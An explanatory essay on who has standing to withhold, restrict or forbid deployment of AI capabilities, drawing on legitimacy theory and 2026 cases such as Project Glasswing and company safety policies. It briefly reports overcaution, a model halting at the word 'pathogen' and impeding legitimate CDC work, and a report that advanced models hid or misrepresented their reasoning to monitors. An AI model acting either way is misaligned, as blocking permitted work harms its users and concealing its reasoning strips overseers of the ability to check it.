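# Who can legitimately refuse to deploy an AI capability, and what justification refusal requires

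## What it means to refuse to deploy an AI capability

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or recognising a face. Deploying a capability means using it or making it available, from internal use at the company that built it to public release. A refusal to deploy is a decision by a person or organisation to withhold a capability, limit it, withdraw it, decline to adopt it or forbid it to others. A chatbot declining a user's request is a separate subject. Companies, governments, intelligence agencies and standards bodies all make such decisions to refuse deployment, and the people who go without a capability as a result can fairly ask who gave them the authority to decide and what their reasons were.

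Suppose a company trains a model to read medical records, and its testers find that the model can often identify patients from records without names. A hospital could use this ability to trace people who don't know their heart implant is faulty, but a blackmailer could use it too. The company offers the model to twenty hospitals instead of selling it openly. One hospital turns it down because its staff can't check the model's matches. Six months later, the national health regulator orders everyone in the country to stop using the model on patient records. The company, the hospital and the regulator have each said no to the same model. Any one of these refusals could leave a man with a faulty implant untraced, but he would have a different complaint in each case.

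### Six ways of saying no

The company in the story refused deployment in two ways. It first withheld the model, keeping it entirely to itself for some months. It then limited access, offering the model to twenty selected hospitals but not to the general public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Solaiman's account of release as a gradient, which runs from a fully closed model, through staged release and hosted access, to a model whose weights (its numerical parameters) anyone can download. The developer gives up control as the model becomes more open. The same range includes Shevlane's structured access, in which the developer offers the capability only through an interface it runs, so that it can monitor users and cut them off. A developer that limits access must also choose the users, and *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing them by field of expertise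 may miss contributions nobody foresaw.

A company can refuse a particular customer or use even when its model is on general sale. For example, it might refuse to supply the model to an insurer that wants to link applicants to past illnesses. It might also let a hospital use the model to trace implants but not to pursue unpaid bills.

If the company later catches a hospital clerk looking up her neighbours and switches the model off for that hospital, it is withdrawing something it had released. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five such corrections: restricting particular users, capping how often people can use the model, disabling a capability or feature, barring a use, and shutting the model down. Four of the five leave the model running, so a developer can refuse one capability and keep the rest of the system available. The list comes from *Deployment Corrections*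 (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which adds that users may depend on the model by the time the developer acts, a difficulty that withholding does not have. Withdrawal also requires that the developer still control the copies, so nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

The hospital that turned down the offer was declining to adopt. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, study the wider class of decisions not to build an AI system, or to stop building or using one, and they treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. Their literature review sorts the reasons into six groups, including ethical concerns, a lack of money or expertise, technical problems and legal worries. People therefore often decide against a system for reasons other than conscience; the hospital, for example, might have declined because the model did not fit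 its records system.

The regulator, finally, was forbidding others to deploy. It had no model of its own to hold back.

### Why refusal needs a justification

The case of the man with the implant is one reason not to treat refusal as a safe default that needs no defence. Members of the public seem to recognise this too. Chappidi and Singh cite work by Mun and colleagues in which lay people were asked about the effects of not developing various AI tools. They wanted to avoid needless technical fixes but also feared losing the benefits.

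A case from 2026 gives some idea of the size of those benefits. In April, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, gave a small group of large US organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the general public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws publicly disclosed by firms in this programme, Project Glasswing, with those disclosed by Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

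These results support limited access, because the chosen defenders found more flaws and Mosk saw no sign that attackers benefited from the extra disclosures. But the same numbers also roughly measure what everyone outside the programme went without. Outsiders also had to compete with the insiders. Independent researchers sell the flaws they find to software firms, and a researcher who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved on to other firms' code. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, because Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules, and a repaired flaw helps only those who install the repair. Still, limited access can plainly favour those who keep it, and these usually include the developer, as they did here, where Anthropic was one of its own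 launch partners.

A refusal may also leave much of the risk in place. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. A state agency can steal the model or use a foreign one, but a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't. Commey assumes that each group obtains a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. If a model would add capability q to a group, releasing it today adds q·e^(−λt) to that group's expected capability at time t, because some of the group would have had a substitute by then anyway. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, release would have added about 0.39q to the attackers and 0.50q to the defenders, so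 withholding holds the defenders back more in this example.

The rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that companies should release. Opportunists with almost no other route, such as the blackmailer, gain nearly the whole of q from a release, and nobody can undo the release of downloadable weights. For some values of the inputs, strict control is the best policy. But the model does show that a capability being dangerous is not enough to establish that withholding it makes people safer, and anyone who claims that it does must also say who would be delayed and for how long.

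### Being able to refuse, having the right to, and having standing

The question "Can a company refuse to deploy an AI capability?" could be about whether the company is able to refuse, whether the law allows it to, or whether others should respect the refusal.

The ability to refuse deployment comes from control over something that deployment needs, such as servers, money or a licence. An aggrieved engineer who wipes the servers briefly has that control. A company has a stronger legal right to refuse than the engineer does, since the law in most countries leaves businesses fairly free to choose their customers. A refusal can be lawful and still lack standing, which is the entitlement to make a refusal that others should respect. For example, a company that cuts off a hospital because its director criticised the company in a newspaper may be acting lawfully, but it gives nobody else a reason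 to respect the decision. (Lawyers also use "standing" for the right to bring a court case, which is more clearly called "standing to sue".) Political philosophers draw a similar line for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates effective authority, which people obey, from legitimate authority, which holds the right to rule.

A person can also have a claim to be heard but no power to stop a deployment. This is true of the patients whose records the model reads, and often of the people who study the risks. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI governance produces plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments but gives hardly anyone formal authority to block a harmful use, so every party can disclaim control while the harm goes ahead. It proposes a protected veto, which would let one party block a deployment that others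 want. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds the same separation at the largest AI companies. The companies build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can inspect and warn but not stop a deployment, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Both papers describe well who lacks the power to stop a deployment. But being right about a danger does not settle whether someone should have that power, which depends on where standing comes from.

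### Refusing for oneself and refusing for everyone

When one hospital declined the model, the other nineteen still used it. If the refusal was a mistake, the other hospitals' results would soon show it, and some of the first hospital's patients could go elsewhere in the meantime. The regulator's order bound all twenty hospitals, including any that had checked the model carefully and disagreed. If the order was a mistake, no hospital in the country was still using the model on its records in a way that would reveal it.

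Forbidding others to deploy a capability needs more justification than abstaining, because it overrides their judgement and removes much of the evidence that could show the ban was wrong. Forbidding can still be right. If the nineteen hospitals' use of the model exposes patients who were treated at the twentieth, the twentieth protects nobody by abstaining. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe AI companies as being in a similar position, since each can slow only its own work.

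The company's refusal is harder to classify. It formally resembles the hospital's, because a developer that limits access is deciding about its own product. But if nobody else offers anything comparable, the company has in practice decided for everyone. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) objects to Project Glasswing on these grounds. It reports that no African body was part of the programme, and argues that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change a decision that belonged to a private company in the United States.

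The wait for a substitute, Commey's 1/λ, is a rough measure of how far a private refusal reaches. A company has refused mostly for itself if its rivals will sell the same capability next month, but for many others if it has a two-year lead. Mythos's builders forecast that equivalent models would spread within six to twelve months, according to the paper on Africa. For that long, at least, a developer owes outsiders something closer to what a regulator owes them. It owes somewhat less because a regulator threatens penalties while a developer only declines to serve, and because making a company sell something it believes to be dangerous would itself need a strong justification.

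### Two senses of legitimacy

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025) begins with two questions that the word "legitimacy" covers: why people put up with power, and whether they should.

A decision is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it as rightful. The German sociologist Max Weber traced such acceptance to tradition, faith in a leader, or trust in the legality of the rules. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), a standard review of the sociological work on organisations, Mark Suchman similarly treats legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is proper by shared norms. If people accepted the medical company's refusal as rightful because they admired its founder, the refusal would be legitimate in this sense. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives the example of social media platforms, which let far more people speak and organise, though the public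 still asked what right a handful of firms had to set the rules. A developer could face the same question even if it judged every risk correctly.

In the normative sense, legitimacy depends on whether people have good reason to accept a decision. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define it as the right to rule, and say that those subject to a legitimate institution have "content-independent" reasons to comply or at least not to interfere, which hold whatever one thinks of the particular rule. A tenant may believe that an arbitrator got the rent wrong and still have reason to pay it. Similarly, a legitimate refusal gives those affected reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. The word "legitimacy", used without qualification, is best kept for this normative sense.

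Popularity therefore doesn't make a refusal legitimate, and a legitimate refusal can still be mistaken. Buchanan and Keohane think it is important to allow for such mistakes, because if people respected only institutions that met their own full standard of justice, they would never agree on any institution to respect.

Their theory concerns bodies that issue rules, like the World Trade Organization, so it applies easily to the regulator. A company that keeps a model on its own servers issues no rules, and the theory applies to it only to the extent that its refusal works like a rule for the people denied access. Abiri argues that private AI firms do exercise this kind of public power, but the argument mostly concerns search engines, content moderation and the limits built into models. Extending it to a product that a company never sold is a further step, and how plausible that step is depends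 on the length of the company's lead.

### Traceability, contestability and public reasons

A body with every right to refuse can still do it badly. If nobody at the company quite knows who drew up the list of twenty hospitals, the refusal lacks traceability, which means being able to reconstruct afterwards who decided, when, on what evidence and under what rule. Without traceability, nobody is answerable for the decision, and the reasons given for it can change later. For example, a company that shelved a model because it ran short of computing power can later say that it did so for safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the decider write a record of the decision before acting, naming those who supplied the evidence and those who objected, though they add that a record that can change nothing is of little use. Project Glasswing shows how ordinary gaps in the record are. Anthropic named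 its twelve launch partners, but Mosk notes that it did not name the more than 40 other organisations that got access at the launch, or the roughly 150 that it added in June. There may be sound security reasons for that, but an outsider cannot tell from Anthropic's list whether African bodies are still excluded.

Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it before someone able to change it. A twenty-first hospital, left off the list through a clerical error, needs someone other than the sales department to appeal to. Contestability guards against mistakes that stand because nobody with the power to correct them has to listen, and more broadly against the arbitrary use of power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes its test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people must have a practical ability to challenge, review and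 override decisions that affect them. A complaints form fails this test if the person reading it cannot alter the list. Even a working appeals panel cannot give a company standing it never had. Abiri argues that procedures like Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what the company's platforms take down, can improve how a firm uses its power without explaining why the firm should have it.

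Public reasons are reasons that people with different interests and values could understand and assess. "The model is too dangerous" does not qualify, because others would have to take it on trust. A hospital, a patients' group and a rival company could all examine a statement such as "In our tests the model identified four patients in ten from records without names, and we have found no way to prevent it." The requirement is meant to stop deciders from passing off commercial advantage as caution, or from imposing a private view of the future on people who don't share it. A company will often have a commercial motive too, but its refusal can still be justified if the safety reason is sufficient by itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons must be acceptable to everyone or merely intelligible to them. On either view, the company can withhold the method by which the model identifies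 patients, since a blackmailer could use it, but it must say what harm it feared and what evidence it has.

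## Where the standing to refuse comes from

A hospital that is refused access to a model could ask why the decision was the company's to make, even if the company recorded its refusal carefully, heard appeals and published its evidence. The company might answer that it owns the model, that it would share the blame for any harm, or that it knows the model best. A regulator would more likely point to a law passed by elected representatives, and a patient to the fact that the model reads her records. Each of these five grounds supports some kinds of refusal much better than others.

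### Ownership and freedom of contract

The simplest argument is that the company owns the model, and owners may decide whether to sell what they own, and to whom, unless someone else already has a claim to it. The hospitals have no such claim, so the company may turn them away without having to show that the model is dangerous.

In February 2026, the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. The company refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A commentary from the Internet Governance Project criticises parts of Anthropic's approach to safety but describes the refusal as fully within the company's rights as a private business. Freedom of contract also protects the customer. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department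 could choose contractors closer to its own vision.

If the department had only gone elsewhere, both sides would have been using the same freedom. But Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that officials raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to gain wider authority over the company's products. They also warned that they might label the company a supply chain risk, and did so in March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic would challenge that step in court. The right to choose one's contractors can't justify compelling one of them to supply, so compulsion needs some other justification.

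A company's ownership of a model supports withholding it, limiting access to it and turning down a customer, but gives the company no say over a rival's model that does the same thing. Terms of use are a harder case, because a hospital that signs them has agreed to let the company restrict what it does. How much that agreement counts depends on what alternatives the hospital had. The philosopher David Hume raised a similar doubt about the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) recounts that he compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea, so that staying aboard is hardly consent. The entry also gives the reply that people do bind themselves to avoid something terrible, for example when soldiers lay down their arms in return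 for their safety.

A hospital with no other supplier may still be bound by its contract, but its signature is weak evidence that it finds the terms fair. An owner's freedom not to sell is also weaker when buyers have no alternative. A customer refused by a pharmacist in a large city can go to another shop, but the only pharmacist on an island can decide who gets medicine, and owning the shop is a poor justification for refusing someone who needs insulin. Some philosophers would add that property has always depended on public rules, because the state defines what owners may do when it establishes a system of property and exchange. Followers of John Locke think people have property rights before any state exists, but even they can accept that an owner's right to keep his goods doesn't include a right to govern the people who depend on them.

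### Responsibility for harms one would help cause

It is wrong to knowingly help someone do serious harm. If supplying a capability for a particular use would do this, the supplier has a duty to refuse, and the customer has no right to demand otherwise. This argument doesn't depend on owning the capability, so an engineer can decline to adapt the medical model for blackmail even though her employer owns it.

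Anthropic's refusal over weapons was partly of this type. Amodei argued that current AI systems are too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. This argument holds only if the systems are unreliable and the company knows it. Amodei allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, so this reason for refusing should no longer apply if the systems become reliable and someone supervises them properly.

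Amodei's case against domestic surveillance depends on a more disputed premise, that such surveillance would be wrong even where it is legal because the law had not caught up with AI. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of almost anyone's life. An official who thinks the surveillance is justified won't accept that the company would be complicit in any harm. She might still respect its unwillingness to take part, as people respect a conscientious objector, but that wouldn't entitle the company to decide whether the surveillance goes ahead.

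A common objection to refusing is that somebody else will supply the capability anyway. The Internet Governance Project notes that a more accommodating competitor can immediately undercut a company that sets limits. Taking part may sometimes do less harm than refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Thomas Christiano in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he rightly believes he would be worse at the job than any other candidate. A developer could similarly reason that it should supply a government with some restrictions because its replacement would impose none. But a developer that profits from the sale is a poor judge of whether supplying the capability would do less harm than refusing.

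Some philosophers also hold that people must do their part in a collective effort to secure something morally urgent, even when no single contribution changes the result. That would answer the objection that one developer's refusal changes nothing, if several developers were jointly refusing the same use. A developer that refuses alone avoids complicity but may not protect anyone.

A developer's responsibility for how its model is used therefore best justifies refusing particular customers and uses. It can also justify withholding the whole model if the developer can't serve hospitals without also serving blackmailers. The developer then has to weigh the loss to patients who go without, since most of its customers would have done no harm.

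### Knowledge of the system, and Raz's account of authority

Developers usually know more about their models than anyone else does, but that alone doesn't show that others should defer to them. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe that she is ill, but it doesn't oblige her to have an operation. Justifying a right to decide on the basis of expertise also requires an account of when people should act on another's judgement instead of their own.

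The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered one, which he called the service conception of authority. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that A normally has authority over B if B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Two further claims go with it:

- **Dependence:** A should base directives on reasons that already apply to B. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, for example, and a tax authority tells them how much.
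- **Pre-emption:** A's directive replaces B's own reasons for and against the action. B doesn't add it to the pile and weigh everything again.

Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A team of psychologists might choose better friends for Alf than Alf would, but it has no authority to choose them.

Suppose the medical company discovers that its model confuses patients who had the same operation on the same day, and tells hospitals not to use it for tracing implants. Hospitals already have reason to find the right patients and keep records private. A small hospital with nobody to test the model will probably serve its patients better by obeying than by guessing, so on Raz's account the instruction binds it. A teaching hospital with a good testing team might do better by its own judgement, and if so, the instruction doesn't bind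 it. Raz accepted that authority can bind some and not others in this way, and it made him doubt that states have all the authority they claim. It also weakens a developer's case for imposing one restriction on everyone because it is the expert. A regulator has a better argument for uniformity, since Raz thought political authority came in large part from securing coordination. If one hospital's use puts patients elsewhere at risk, even the teaching hospital may do better under a common rule.

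The hospitals must also be able to tell that deference would help them. Raz's account requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises the account over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A developer that keeps its test results secret might be right about the danger and still fail the condition, because outsiders could not tell its warning from a sales tactic.

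The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a different objection. A client might make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions exactly, but she doesn't wrong the adviser by ignoring them. Raz could reply that the advice is conditional, since nobody has to pursue wealth. That reply leaves the developer in a better position than the adviser, because a hospital can't choose not to care about its patients. Raz also separated a duty to follow a directive from the issuer's right to demand compliance, but a company that expects others to respect its refusal seems to want that right too. Nathan Adams, another philosopher, suggests that whoever issues directives must also be trustworthy and accept the responsibility that comes with the power. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible and that it might look too thin. Requiring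 trustworthiness seems a sensible addition when the issuer is a company with a commercial interest.

Even a trustworthy developer knows its model better than the settings where it is used. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic programmed its model to stop at the word "pathogen" because of concerns about biological weapons, which impeded the US Centers for Disease Control, whose staff have good reason to ask about pathogens. Governments have a similar weakness. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei conceded that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. Knowledge can support restrictions on the matters it covers, which for a developer are mostly what the model can do and how it fails.

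### Democratic authorisation

A regulator that forbids the medical model binds hospitals that disagree with it, including some that may know more. Its best argument rests on fair procedure and holds even if the regulator is wrong about the model. People disagree about how much risk to accept, and on some questions they have to live under one rule. A fair way to choose that rule is a procedure that gives each person an equal say. A hospital that defies the result claims more say than everyone else, so it should comply even if it thinks the ban is a mistake.

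*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A citizen can obey out of respect for her fellow citizens' votes while thinking her own judgement of the policy was better, and Raz's account has trouble with this reason for obeying.

Elections don't authorise whatever the winners want, however. On the democratic view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the right to rule belongs to the legislature, and the executive's authority comes from carrying out the legislature's decisions. A health minister who orders hospitals to stop using a model therefore needs a law that covers the order. Most defenders of this view also deny authority to laws that undermine the basic equality on which democracy rests, such as a law barring hospitals from using a life-saving model on members of one religion.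 And people abroad who lose access to a capability had no vote. No world electorate chooses international institutions either, so Buchanan and Keohane judge them by other standards.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may market medical devices, shows how the ground can work within those limits. By early 2025 it had authorised over 1,250 devices that use AI. Rost rates the FDA's legitimacy as "adequate" and its accountability as "strong", citing its legal mandate, its power to order recalls, and evidence open to review by any qualified person. These are one analyst's ratings. The FDA had also not yet authorised any generative AI device, so its methods may suit the medical model less well.

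Developers have no comparable mandate. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about AI, including when to release it. Abiri would address this by placing companies' rulebooks under binding public law and giving the affected public ways to shape them. Similarly, Amodei proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models before release, and that the government be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. He also asks for safeguards against political favouritism. That request is reasonable given that the government had recently punished his company, but the safeguards would be needed anyway, because an elected official can use a safety law to reward friends.

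### Bearing the consequences

People who would suffer from a mistake have more reason to avoid it than people who wouldn't, and they experience damage that others often don't see. This seems to give them standing to refuse. A patient could therefore refuse to let an AI model use her records, and a hospital that would be held responsible for a leak could decline to adopt the model.

The institution that answers for a decision cannot simply stand in for the people affected by it, because the two bear the consequences differently. Some US courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges are accountable for the sentences that defendants serve. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating, yet Rost reports that defendants can't inspect the program and can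 challenge its use only through ordinary appeals. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue using COMPAS but required written warnings and prohibited judges from letting it determine the sentence.

Affected people also cannot all have a right to stop a deployment. The man with the faulty implant needs the hospital to use the model, and another patient fears exposure. If being affected were enough to block a decision, each could block the choice the other wants. Both can decide about their own records where the system allows it, and both have a claim to be heard before someone decides for everyone.

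### The provider or the organisation that acts

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks whether a model's provider or its deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work, should have the last word in a dispute. The provider has a claim because it knows what the model can do, and the deployer has one because it must answer for the consequences.

Providers have the strongest case for refusing when the danger is severe and hard to see. They may detect before any customer could that a model might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and by the time a customer noticed, it might be too late. Businesses also vary widely in how well they manage risk, so a provider's rule can set a minimum standard for the careless ones. Wang accepts that providers may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic deployments.

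The case for deployers is strongest in ordinary work. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is about to send a file to an outside law firm. The provider sees a file transfer but can't reliably tell whether the firm is an approved partner, the account is personal, or the right manager agreed. The deployer can find out, and a regulator will question the deployer if the file goes astray. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

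Wang therefore argues that the provider should normally decide whether to release a capability at all or connect it to dangerous tools, while the deployer should decide whether a particular action goes ahead in a particular business. Where both kinds of risk are serious, the provider and deployer should both have to approve. Official guidance gives this division some support. Wang finds that the US, Singaporean and Japanese frameworks lean towards deployers, Canada divides responsibility, and the EU leans towards providers but still gives deployers duties.

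The division is sensible, but the paper's scoring makes the deployer's case look stronger than it is. Deployers score higher on five of six criteria, and several of these, such as sensitivity to local context and records that work across different software, concern everyday business actions. A criterion such as whether anyone could undo a mistake would have helped the providers. Wang also recommends a record-keeping scheme from his own earlier work, and acknowledges that this could bias the analysis. He treats Amodei's essay as the clearest statement of provider control, although Amodei asks in it for the government to have the power to block a release.

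Seeing a danger first is a good reason for a provider to be able to stop a release, but it doesn't show that nobody should review the provider's decision. Wang reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Less disclosure makes it harder for others to judge whether they should defer to developers.

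The medical company and the hospital conflict over refusals less often than talk of "final authority" suggests, because the company can decline to supply the model, and the hospital can decline to adopt it, without the other's permission. They conflict when the company supplies the model but forbids a use that the hospital wants.

Wang lists findings that would weaken the case for deployers: businesses with several AI suppliers might find one provider's records sufficient for all their approvals and audits, public frameworks might converge on giving providers nearly exclusive authority, or businesses might accept lasting liability while leaving final decisions to providers. These findings would mostly show what buyers and regulators prefer. A more direct test would be to examine harmful incidents and ask whose information could have prevented them. The results would favour the provider if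 most incidents came from capabilities that only the provider's tests could reveal, and the deployer if most came from a wrong recipient or a missing approval. It would also help to measure how much legitimate work providers' restrictions prevent, since counting harms alone would make the strictest provider look best.

### Which refusals each ground can support

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe control over the most capable AI as a chain from the model through computing power and applications to deployment, with no organisation controlling all of it. The table covers the main actors along that chain and those outside it who can claim a say.

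| Actor | Ownership and contract | Responsibility for harm | Knowledge | Democratic authorisation | Bearing the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withhold, limit access, refuse a customer, withdraw if the contract allows | Refuse a harmful use; withhold everything if it can't separate the uses | Restrict uses that its tests show to be unsafe; otherwise warn | Only what a law assigns to it | Little, since others suffer most of the harm |
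| Cloud company that runs the model | Decline to host it | Decline to host a use it knows to be harmful | Little beyond what it can observe | Only what a law assigns to it | Little |
| Organisation using the model | Decline to adopt, or stop using | Decline uses that would harm the people it serves | Decline uses that don't suit its setting | For a public body, decline within its legal mandate | Decline for itself, without speaking for those it serves |
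| Government or regulator | Decline to buy | Decline harmful uses of its own | Forbid where following its rule helps people act better | Forbid, within the law and its borders | Little of its own |
| International or standards body | Little, since it owns no model | Decline to endorse a harmful use | Advise against a use | Only what governments delegate to it | Little of its own |
| People affected | Keep back data or work they control | Decline to take part | Report harms that others miss | Vote for a ban | Decline for themselves, and have a hearing on the rest |

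## Companies that withhold or limit their own models

A developer that withholds its own model decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough, and outsiders struggle to tell whether it acted out of caution or convenience. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have tried to address this by publishing safety policies that state in advance which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if they find one in a model.

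### How a company reaches the decision

Suppose the medical company had written such a policy. Its testers give the model records without names and count how many patients it identifies. They compare the result with the policy's threshold, say one patient in ten. The model identifies four in ten, so a safety team recommends keeping it off the open market. The executives, perhaps after consulting the board, accept or reject that advice and choose a form of access. In this case, they offer the model to twenty hospitals.

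Real thresholds are harder to apply. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test this directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so Anthropic has used substitutes. When it announced the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company said its models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

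The models can also make the tests less reliable. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) cites sources who say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given a misleading account of it.

When tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to use its judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic 2026). A company in that position has a reason to prefer to find that the threshold has not been reached. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, reports the argument that Anthropic's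 old rules rewarded it for not declaring a threshold reached, since a declaration could bring very costly safeguards or a pause.

### Who decides, and what triggers a refusal

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the final decision to executives. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions and can delay a release.

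Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an unusual body whose members hold no shares in the company, can appoint some of its directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's published risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives it some influence over the evidence but does not let it block a release.

The two companies differ more over what triggers a refusal. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Anthropic once similarly required stricter safeguards for a model that crossed a threshold. If Anthropic could not make the risk acceptable, it was supposed to pause, whatever its competitors were doing.

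In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that commitment. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to meet the stricter industry standard only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting it too. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

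Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint might make things worse. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards it would need at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

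The first argument is a reasonable case for training a model but a weaker one for releasing it. A company that withholds a finished model loses revenue, and eventually the research that revenue would have funded, but its researchers can still study the model in the meantime. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make the company's own model any safer to sell. It matters mainly because withholding the model achieves less if customers can soon buy the same capability elsewhere.

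Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed itself to pausing, and that the company was responsible for this. He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly. A company's safety policy is therefore a useful public statement of its intentions, which others can cite when criticizing it, but is much weaker than a contract or a law. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though it is equally free not to pause.

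### Three refusals in 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its text-writing model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse the full one to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Claude Mythos Preview was a much more serious case, because others had confirmed the danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them a year earlier. It also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. According to Mosk, Anthropic hadn't trained the model to hack, and the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

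Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and let the organisations it had selected use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many of the launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and the June expansion covered organisations in more than fifteen countries.

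Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any point, for reasons unrelated to this model. Anthropic already didn't offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to companies with majority owners there, wherever those companies operated. A Chinese phone maker and a small German software firm could both have lacked access to Mythos in April, but a general rule about nationality would have excluded the first, and a decision about who most needed the model would have excluded the second. The model's danger is therefore at best a partial justification for refusing the phone maker.

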